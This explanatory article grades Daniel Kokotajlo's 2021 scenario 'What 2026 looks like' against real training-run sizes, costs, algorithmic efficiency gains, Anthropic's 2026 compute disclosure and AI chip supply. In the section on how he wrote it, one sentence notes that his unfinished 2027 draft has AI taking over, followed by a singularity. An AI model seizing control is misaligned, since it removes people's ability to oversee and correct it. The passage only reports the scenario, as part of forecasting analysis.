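# How a 2021 forecast of AI spending and economic impact compares with the actual investment boom

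## What the 2021 forecast said about spending, chips and growth

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about a year old, and ChatGPT was more than a year away. Most of the story is about what AI systems can do and how they change politics and online debate. It also makes claims about what the largest models cost to train, whether there are enough chips to train them, whether developers earn back what they spend, and whether AI raises economic growth.

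In 2021, Kokotajlo assumed fairly restrained spending on training and no acceleration of world growth by 2026. An investment boom followed, and company accounts, chip industry data and national statistics now cover most of the period. He may have set the inputs too low and still been right that the effect on growth would be small. If so, it matters whether the effect was small for the reasons he expected.

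A training run is the single long computation that produces a model, and its cost excludes experiments, staff and serving users. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, so a run of 5×10^25 FLOP takes fifty trillion trillion operations. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Companies deduct this spending from profit over several years as depreciation. GDP is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and world GDP is the total for all countries.

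### How Kokotajlo wrote it

According to his own short biography, Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, then went to the Center on Long-Term Risk and later to OpenAI. He quit OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. He was at the Center on Long-Term Risk at the time of the 2021 forecast, which the center's research page dates to 6 August.

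The forecast began at an online workshop that Kokotajlo ran with Katja Grace of AI Impacts on 25 and 26 June 2021. In *Vignettes workshop* (2021), Kokotajlo asked participants to write plausible future histories, criticize the implausible parts of one another's, and revise. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), one aim of such writing is to check whether abstract views about the future of AI have any plausible concrete instance. AI Impacts also acknowledged that it had no systematic way to select an unbiased set of scenarios. Kokotajlo wrote the first half of his story at the workshop and the second, harder half afterwards, with comments from a fairly long list of readers.

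He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on for each later year. This keeps the story consistent, but it makes the whole forecast much less likely to be right than any one chapter. If each chapter had a 50% chance of being roughly right given the chapters before it, the full five-year path would have about a 3% chance. An error in one year also carries into later years, so the claims about chips in 2024 and 2026, for example, are not independent tests of his judgment.

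Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that he knew of no equally detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible, which is a weaker claim than calling this one likely. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. He said that writing it had made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and at several points he kept something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better. He invited anyone who wanted to hold the divergence against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable demand, but it also means that graders have had almost no similar forecasts to compare with his.

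The forecast seemed bolder to some readers than to others in 2021. When the commenter Thane (2025) asked how speculative the post had felt then, Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found it about right. He thought it mostly extended "business-as-usual" trends in AI capability and worked out their effects on society.

The published text stops at 2026, although Kokotajlo had meant to continue until the story reached some kind of end state. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he "basically chickened out" when he got to 2027, deleted the last chapter and published the rest. In a later review posted under *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, with a "singularity" following somewhere between 2027 and 2029. His forecast of an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 was therefore a claim about timing, since in his story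 AI has little visible effect on world GDP until very shortly before it transforms the world. Somebody who thinks AI will never do much for growth could have made the same forecast for 2026 for the opposite reason.

### The economic claims, year by year

In explaining why he wrote the forecast, Kokotajlo quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a trajectory with a specific world GDP for every year until an "insane intelligence explosion". *What 2026 looks like* does not give that much detail. The comment thread shows that Kokotajlo added its explicit lines on training compute and world GDP on 7 August 2021, the day after posting, because Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, had summarised the post as mainly qualitative. He still added them well before the events they concern, so they deserve the same treatment as the rest of the text.

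| Year | Claim | What there is to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The chatbot market, about $2 billion worldwide in 2021, grows faster than the projected 30% a year | A growth rate |
| 2023 | The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and last a year | A range of costs and a duration |
| 2023 | These runs take a significant fraction of the chip output of Nvidia and others | A share, with no threshold |
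| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to repay training costs within a year or so | A ratio |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger model appears; the largest run is about 5×10^25 FLOP | A number |
| 2024 | The chip shortage starts to ease because the industry has built many new factories | A direction |
| 2024 | Any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect | A limit set by the statistics |
| 2025 | Training a giant model takes a tenth of the compute that it took in 2020 | A number |
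| 2025 | Compute for training giant models costs a tenth of its 2020 price | A number |
| 2026 | AI assistants work for serious economic tasks, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | A count of users |
| 2026 | The stock market is "going crazy" about AI products and start-ups | A direction |
| 2026 | A new chip shortage begins, although many new factories are going up | A direction |
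| 2026 | AI products have not yet accelerated world GDP growth | A growth rate and its cause |

Much of the story depends on its two claims for 2025. The first is that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance, improves tenfold between 2020 and 2025, partly through better selection of training data. The second is that the price of each chip operation also falls tenfold over that period. Training cost is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each, so it falls a hundredfold, and a model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 costs ten million in 2025. Spread evenly over five years, that is a drop of about 60% a year.

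By 2025, a developer with an unchanged budget would get what would have cost a hundred times as much in 2020. Training runs can therefore stop growing in 2024 in the story, and working assistants can still arrive in 2026. In between, companies fine-tune their models (train them further for particular uses) and make them run longer before they answer. Larger models return in the 2026 chapter, but it gives no price or FLOP count for them.

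Kokotajlo based these rates on the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who published a long forecast of AI progress in 2020. In a note to the 2025 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, he estimated that his projections had costs falling and algorithms improving about 50% faster than hers in the near term. He deliberately kept training budgets modest, setting willingness to spend, the most that any developer will pay for one training run in a given year, a little lower than she did.

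In the forecast, chip supply lags demand because demand can jump within months, while a new fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips, takes years to build. The industry catches up in 2024 with demand from the first wave of excitement, then falls behind again in 2026 as AI assistants increase demand. The 2024 chapter also describes a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls and tariffs. In the forecast, this hardly slows hardware progress, partly because AI has begun to help design chips.

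On growth Kokotajlo offered a comparison more than a mechanism. The internet did not accelerate world GDP growth, he wrote, and the new AI products have not done so yet either; tech companies gain, some workers lose their jobs to automation, and people say that the economy is doing well. (In a 2020 essay he had already argued against using GDP to judge how close transformative AI is.)

### Which claims have numbers in them

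Only a few of the forecast's claims include a figure precise enough to be proved wrong. The clearest are the 5×10^25 FLOP, the two tenfold falls and, more loosely, the "hundreds of millions of dollars", which could mean anything from about $200 million to $900 million. The figures for model size are hard to reconcile with each other. In the forecast, the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023, nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, and by 2025 models are "trillions of parameters big already".

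The forecast contains no figure for revenue, and whether its claim about revenue holds depends on which revenue and costs are counted. A company that spends $300 million on a training run and takes in $300 million over the following year has met the condition as written. It may still lose a great deal of money, since it must also pay for wages, experiments and inference.

Both statements about GDP are weaker than they may seem. An effect "too small to detect" may still be real, and whether anyone detects it depends as much on the quality of the statistics as on AI. The 2026 line is about acceleration, a rise in the growth rate. If the world economy grew by 3% a year both before and during the boom, the line would be correct even if AI had supplied part of that 3%. Showing that it was wrong would require both faster world growth and some reason to attribute the increase to AI.

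A larger gap is that *What 2026 looks like* gives no figure for investment by the AI industry as a whole, for data centres or for the cloud companies' capex. It offers only phrases such as "tons of VC money" for 2023 and "capital is pouring in" for 2026. The enormous total investment in AI therefore doesn't contradict any number in the text. A fair comparison would use Kokotajlo's figure for a single training run and his general picture of companies preferring, for two years, to refine their models rather than build bigger ones.

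### How others, and Kokotajlo himself, have graded it

The most systematic grading so far is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Spicer extracted everything that could pass for a meaningful prediction from the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024, then scored each prediction for correctness and difficulty. Correctness ranged from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty ranged from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Spicer spent roughly an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick search when particularly unsure. Spicer changed several scores after the forecaster Eli Lifland saw the first version, but Lifland did not review every item carefully.

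| Grade | 2022 chapter | 2023 chapter | 2024 chapter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Claims graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column of the table gives totals for the three chapters. Spicer's printed totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong claims are each one too low. With the corrected counts, 54% of the claims were right and 20% were wrong, and the share that was right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer put the average correctness at 1.43 out of 2, but the table's counts give about 1.34. The difference is small, and scores assigned intuitively in an hour aren't precise to two decimal places.

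The count also depends on how the text is divided into claims. Spicer had OpenAI's o3-mini extract predictions from the same text, and it found two that Spicer had missed. One was that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year. For comparison, Spicer cited an earlier study that used the same scoring and gave Isaac Asimov's predictions an average correctness of 0.82. Spicer conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

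The overall score is at best a rough guide to the accuracy of the economic claims. It also covers claims about chatbots, propaganda and safety research, and it leaves out two later economic claims, the hundredfold fall in costs and the 2026 statement about world GDP. Still, the three predictions Spicer found most impressive were all about inputs and revenue: the repayment of training costs, the pause in model size and the figure of 5×10^25 FLOP. The easing of the chip shortage was one of the two that seemed furthest off.

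Spicer's impression was that specific technical claims had done better than claims about society at large, and Nardo (2026) reached much the same view in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, in December 2026. The economy doesn't fit neatly into either category. Nardo lists it among the things that are harder to forecast than technology, yet counts the revenue claim among the mostly technical successes, and doesn't mention the chip shortages or GDP. Scott Alexander was more favorable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", and then immediately listing a few exceptions. Alexander was a co-author of *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is not a neutral judge.

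Kokotajlo assessed his own forecast in June 2026, in an interview with the magazine Asterisk that Collier (2026) published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The interview does not score the predictions. Clara Collier brings up many of the facts, and Kokotajlo concedes or disputes the point. He thought reality had come closer to the story than even he had expected. He agreed that he had overestimated how fast chip factories would be built, but called his predictions "insufficiently quantitative" to show by how much. He thought he had, if anything, slightly underestimated the spread of AI through the economy, and offered as an example that he had "specifically said there wouldn't be GDP growth" from AI in 2026. The 2021 text actually makes a weaker claim, that world growth would not accelerate, which is compatible with AI having contributed to growth.

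## The size and cost of the largest training runs

The cost of a training run is the number of operations in it divided by the number of operations that a dollar buys:

cost = FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar

The developer chooses the size of the run. Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. Two of the six make a prediction and four adjust the parameters afterwards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its run took about 3.1×10^23 FLOP. FLOP per dollar depends on the speed of the chips, the share of that speed the developer manages to use, and the price of an hour of chip time.

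A model's performance also depends on algorithmic efficiency, so a developer who wants a better model can pay for more operations, wait until operations are cheaper, or find better methods. Kokotajlo made assumptions about all three in 2021, and some held up much better than others.

### Cotra's report and the forecast's trends

Kokotajlo took his trends from Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, and more concretely as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast as before. Her report estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Its rough guides are biological quantities, such as the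 computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. To estimate when a developer could afford the training run, Cotra also had to forecast prices, algorithms and spending.

According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. Spending would then double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion, and grow more slowly after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra based this path on how much companies might pay for a whole project to develop transformative AI and what share of that money would go to the final training run. Her conservative estimate for 2025 was $300 million. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that the compute needed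 for a given result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years.

Kokotajlo's 50% faster improvement sounds like a small disagreement with this. Over five years, a price that halves every 2.5 years falls fourfold, and a compute requirement that halves every two years falls between five- and sixfold. Together they make a given level of performance about 23 times cheaper. Kokotajlo's two tenfold falls make it 100 times cheaper. Because the improvements compound, going 50% faster means raising the saving to the power of one and a half, and 23 to that power is about 110. His description of the gap was therefore accurate, at least against the fast end of Cotra's range, but it left him with a saving more than four times as large as hers. (The match is approximate, since the rates that Hadshar lists are for the years from 2025.)

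The two forecasters agreed more closely on the price of compute than on how fast it would change. In the 2020 version of Cotra's model, a dollar buys 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025. A footnote to *What 2026 looks like* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $6 million, or roughly 5×10^16 FLOP per dollar, and a tenfold improvement gives 5×10^17 in 2025. They differed more on the size of training runs. At Cotra's price, a billion dollars buys 4×10^26 FLOP, eight times the 5×10^25 that Kokotajlo gave for the largest run of 2024.

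### Checking the forecast against itself

A run of 5×10^25 FLOP is about 160 times as large as GPT-3's and would cost nearly $1 billion at GPT-3's price per operation. If prices fall tenfold in five years, they fall about fourfold in three, so the same run would cost about $240 million in 2023. This fits the "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the forecast's 2023 chapter. The run would cost about $150 million by 2024 and a little under $100 million by 2025.

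Kokotajlo expected spending to be a bit lower than Cotra did. Steady exponential growth from $6 million in 2020 to her forecast of $1 billion in 2025 would give about $130 million in 2023 and $360 million in 2024. Kokotajlo's forecast was above that path in 2023 and fell below it only because he expected developers to stop making their runs bigger after that.

Growing 160-fold between mid-2020 and the end of 2023 means doubling slightly faster than every six months, which was a restrained assumption in 2021. A 2018 OpenAI analysis had found a doubling time of under four months, though Hadshar notes that later work with more data suggested about six. At one doubling every four months, the largest run at the end of 2023 would have been about 1,400 times as large as GPT-3's. In *AI and Compute*, published in January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security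 and Emerging Technology argued that growth at the pace OpenAI had found would soon become unaffordable and that progress would have to rely more on better algorithms. Kokotajlo had included much the same idea in his story five months earlier.

His parameter counts are harder to defend. A run of 5×10^25 FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters implies about 17 trillion tokens of training data, which turned out to be a realistic amount. But the forecast then jumps to trillions of parameters by 2025, straight after the pause in model size. Distinguishing total from active parameters could make this jump defensible. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and training compute depends on the active ones. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model might have 10 trillion parameters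 in total and perhaps 800 billion active. Developers already knew of such designs in 2021, but the forecast does not mention them, so this reading is charitable and the jump looks like a slip.

### Runs up to 2024

Few developers publish the size of their training runs. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, so that run is the best single comparison with the forecast. Most other figures are estimates by outside analysts, based on the developer's hardware, the length of the run, or the model's likely size and training data. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

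| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the forecast's 5×10^25 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 0.006 | Developer |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 0.4 | Outside estimate |
| Gemini Ultra | Announced December 2023 | about 5×10^25 | 1 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 0.8 | Developer |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | about 3×10^25 | 0.6 | Outside estimate |
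| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | over 10^26 | more than 2 | Outside estimate |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 3×10^26 or more | 6 or more | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5×10^26 | 10 | Outside estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10^26 | less than 2 | Developer |

Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Three years in advance, Kokotajlo forecast half a trillion parameters and 5×10^25 FLOP, both within about a third of Llama 3.1's actual values. No model released in 2023 or 2024 clearly exceeds his compute figure. He overestimated the length of the largest runs, which he expected to take a year. Meta reported about 31 million hours of chip time for Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or around 80 days if they all ran together.

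Spicer graded the 5×10^25 FLOP figure as right, citing DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3.5×10^24 FLOP. A commenter objected that V3 falls short by more than a factor of ten and proposed Grok 2 instead. The objection is fair, but Grok 2 is not quite the right test either, because Kokotajlo's figure was for the most compute anyone uses on one run, so only the largest run can confirm it. Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 support Spicer's verdict much better than V3 does.

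The accuracy of Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024 depends on whether a run is dated by its training or by the model's release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that Grok 3 took about ten times as much compute as Grok 2, and did most of that training before the end of 2024, although it released the model in February 2025. If Grok 3 counts as a 2024 run, the largest run of that year was probably at least six times the size he expected; otherwise his forecast was nearly exact. His text says "spent", which favours dating runs by training.

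### What those runs cost

Llama 3.1 also provides a check on the forecast's prices. Dividing Meta's total training computation by its chip hours gives about 1.2×10^18 FLOP per chip hour, roughly a third of the H100's rated speed. At two to three dollars per chip hour, a common rental price by late 2024, a dollar bought between 4×10^17 and 6×10^17 FLOP, eight to twelve times as much as each dollar of GPT-3's $6 million had bought. Kokotajlo expected a tenfold improvement by 2025, so his price forecast was close and perhaps slightly too cautious.

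At those rental prices, the Llama run cost $60 million to $90 million. A company that owns its chips pays less. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 can perform about 2.2×10^10 operations a second per dollar of purchase price. If the chips last four years and run at the same third of their rated speed, the Llama run cost about $40 million, excluding electricity, buildings and staff.

In 2024, Epoch AI researchers led by Ben Cottier had used a similar method for earlier models. They estimated the purchase cost of each chip cluster, assigned the training run a portion based on how much of the chips' useful life it used, and added the cost of energy. This gave about $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. At cloud rental prices, their estimates were $78 million and $191 million. The gap is wider for Gemini Ultra because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a retail price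 for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which may include work that the other figures leave out.

On most of these measures, training runs of the size Kokotajlo expected cost less than he expected. He forecast a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and the real figure was probably between $30 million and $200 million. Nobody had to pay a premium for being early. His cost claim is right only if one uses rental prices for Gemini or takes a generous view of what Altman was counting. For single runs up to 2024, the forecast's dollar figure was, if anything, too high, which counts against the idea that the forecast set its inputs too low.

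### Larger runs in 2025, and what other forecasters expected

Kokotajlo's restrained forecast proved too low in 2025. Cottier and his colleagues had found that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, and had projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, had cost close to half a billion dollars. At the Llama run's rental rate of $2 an hour, it would have cost about $800 million. The compute used in the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, again doubling every six months or slightly less. The trend that Kokotajlo had followed up to 2023 continued, at least at xAI.

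Other companies behaved more as the 2025 chapter of *What 2026 looks like* predicted. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and into letting models work for longer before they answer. But xAI doesn't fit the prediction, and the chapter's claim about the largest run is wrong if even one company exceeds it.

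Cotra's 2020 projection was more accurate for 2025. It put the largest training run at 4×10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4, although its $1 billion cost was somewhat high. By 2022 she had raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8×10^18, because newer chips were two to three times better than those she had started from, large buyers got discounts of a similar size, and developers were using about half of their chips' maximum speed instead of a third. She also thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely than before. At the revised price, $1 billion would have bought nearly 4×10^27 FLOP, several times more than any run on record for that year, so her original combination of spending and price gave the better forecast.

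Superforecasters, people with a history of unusually accurate predictions, did worse. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, their median forecast was that the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of compute. Hadshar reported that estimates of existing runs had already passed this in 2023. Many of the superforecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. They expected spending after 2024 to double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. Their implied number of operations was closer, because they also expected 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $35 million buys about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, half of Kokotajlo's figure and slightly more than GPT-4 used.

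GPT-4 may also explain why the forecast looked too fast for a while. Around the end of 2022, a reader told Kokotajlo that GPT-3 was not yet obsolete, contrary to his chapter on 2022. He conceded that he had expected the public models of that December to be somewhat better. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August but had not yet released it. Cotra had allowed for such a gap. She expected that the most expensive training run at any time would be one the public had not seen, and that it might cost two to eight times as much as the largest released one.

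### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). It was then common to assume that every leading model took several times 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same statement online and added that many of the models were well below 10^26.

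According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the totals in the statement include reinforcement learning and the other training that follows the initial training on text. So Anthropic was not leaving a large later stage out of the totals.

The claim covers only most of the models, so the largest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, could each have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting it, and that the same was probably true of Opus 5.5. The claim also covers only released models. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts end with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is markedly more capable than anything on sale.

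The figure does not apply to other companies either. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of his post. Since June, Anthropic has asked that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it had earlier supported in California, because the higher threshold would miss some capable models.

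Nesov, a careful outside analyst, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3×10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he used a figure about four times smaller and halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. Such estimates are difficult partly because the amount of work in a FLOP depends on the number format. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations in the same time, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format can get the hardware right and the count wrong by a factor of two.

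The disclosure weakens the view that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast set the size of training runs far too low. A frontier model of 2026 can take less than twice the compute he gave for the largest run of 2024. At the prices Meta would have paid to rent chips for Llama 3.1, a run just under 10^26 FLOP costs $160 million to $240 million, which is still "hundreds of millions" at most. But his number was a maximum, so the size of typical models can't show that it was right. Grok 4 still exceeds it tenfold if the outside estimate is right, though there is more reason to doubt that estimate now than there was before December. Nesov also expects Anthropic's next, larger model to take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which would not contradict the forecast's 2026 chapter because that chapter sets no limit.

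### Algorithms improved much faster than Kokotajlo assumed

If the largest runs were this modest, they can't by themselves explain how far models have advanced since 2024. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from 2026, similarly attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to larger runs and more spending on data.

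*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with Kokotajlo's assumption. AI tests become too easy within a few years, so scores from different periods are hard to compare. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places the difficulty of tests and the ability of AI models on a single scale, even for AI models that never took the same test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale fell about sixfold a year.

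| Estimate | Rate of improvement in efficiency | Improvement over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 3- to 6-fold |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Tenfold in five years | 10-fold |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Compute needed halves every 1.6 years | 9-fold |
| Epoch AI on image recognition, December 2022 | Compute needed halves every 0.75 years | 100-fold |
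| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Sixfold a year | 7,800-fold |

The last figure is an extrapolation and too uncertain to rely on. Even without it, two years of sixfold annual improvement give a 36-fold gain, more than three times what Kokotajlo allowed for five years. His forecast was bolder than Cotra's on this point but still far too cautious. The superforecasters, who were asked only about image recognition, made a similar forecast.

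Some of the gap comes from measuring different things. Kokotajlo wrote about the compute needed to pre-train a giant model, the stage in which it learns from text, whereas test scores also reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 has the better loss. Estimates based on test scores count these gains beyond pretraining as efficiency, so the sixfold rate overstates how wrong Kokotajlo was about pretraining itself.

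Many new methods help large models a great deal but small ones hardly at all. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The same change might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in one of 10^25. Retraining GPT-3 today would therefore save less than the gains at the frontier suggest. Kokotajlo's claim was about giant models, so the gains at large scale are the relevant ones, but they cannot be applied directly to GPT-3's original training cost.

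His estimate of the combined saving was too low for the same reason. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell about 1,000-fold in five years, while he forecast a 100-fold fall. Prices fell roughly as he expected, so nearly all of the difference comes from algorithms improving faster than he forecast. In the cost model, this error made his forecast of capability too slow but barely affected his run sizes, because developers who get more from each operation have less need of a bigger run.

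Training efficiency may also have improved faster in 2026. In late November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluator METR, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than between 2022 and 2025 (with a range of four to ten times). Loss can fall because runs are larger or because methods are better, and the loss data alone don't show which happened. Measures of what the models can do have also not accelerated to match. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods became available in 2026 and improve models about as much as tripling the compute would. If he is right, a model as good as Anthropic's first Fable 5, which may have taken 3×10^26 FLOP to train, would now need about 10^26.

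## Chip supply, shortages and new factories

Better algorithms reduce the chips needed for any one result, but AI companies still wanted more chips every year. By May 2026, chip supply had become the tightest limit on how fast they could add computing power, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Kokotajlo had expected a shortage in 2026. He had also expected a single training run to take a significant fraction of Nvidia's output in 2023 and new chip factories to ease an earlier shortage in 2024, but neither happened as he described.

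### Making an AI chip

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. The most important is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC prints circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the finished wafer into dies, the small rectangles that do the calculations. It does this work in clean rooms, because one speck of dust can destroy a chip.

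Three other companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all the memory. Ordinary working memory is called DRAM. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM dies and gets data to the processor much faster. HBM matters most for inference, where response speed depends heavily on how quickly the chip can move data. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as one of ordinary DRAM, so a memory maker that switches a production line to HBM produces less memory.

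The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Since a finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging, the scarcest of the three limits how many chips Nvidia can sell.

Packaging capacity can grow much faster than fab capacity. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, largely because of the clean rooms. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) revisits an August 2023 industry forecast that expected CoWoS packaging capacity to rise from about 15,000 wafers a month to between 25,000 and 30,000 in 2025. By January 2025, analysts expected TSMC alone to exceed 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year.

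### One training run's share of Nvidia's output

A training run's share of Nvidia's output can be estimated by dividing the number of chips in the cluster by the number of chips Nvidia ships in a year:

share = chips in the cluster ÷ chips shipped

Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs (the type of chip it sells for AI) in 2023, according to a count reported by Data Center Dynamics (2024). Meta's chips equal 0.4% of that total, but the count includes cheaper chips unsuited to large training runs.

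Nvidia's revenue gives a stricter estimate of how many AI chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates that 80% to 85% of the company's data-centre revenue comes from AI chips, and divides that amount by the price of a chip. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* (2024) puts data-centre revenue at $42 billion for 2023 and about $110 billion for 2024. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the AI-chip share of that revenue comes to about 1.2 million H100s in 2023 and 3 million in 2024.

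The research firm Omdia directly estimated H100 shipments at about 300,000 for the second quarter of 2023 (Zuhair, 2023, *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*) and about 500,000 for the third (APH Networks, *Nvidia Reportedly Sold 500,000 H100 AI GPUs in Q3 Alone*).

| Training run | Chips | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 26,000 A100s (inferred) | 2.67 million data-centre GPUs from all makers, 2022 | 1% |
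| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 H100s | 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2023 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 H100s | 1.2 million H100s, inferred from 2023 revenue | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 H100s | 800,000 H100s in two quarters of 2023 | 2% |
| Grok 3 | about 100,000 H100s | 3 million H100s, inferred from 2024 revenue | 3% |

The figure for GPT-4 assumes that OpenAI trained it for three months on A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, at a third of their rated speed. The Grok 3 row uses the size of xAI's Memphis cluster when it started up in 2024. xAI later enlarged the cluster, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

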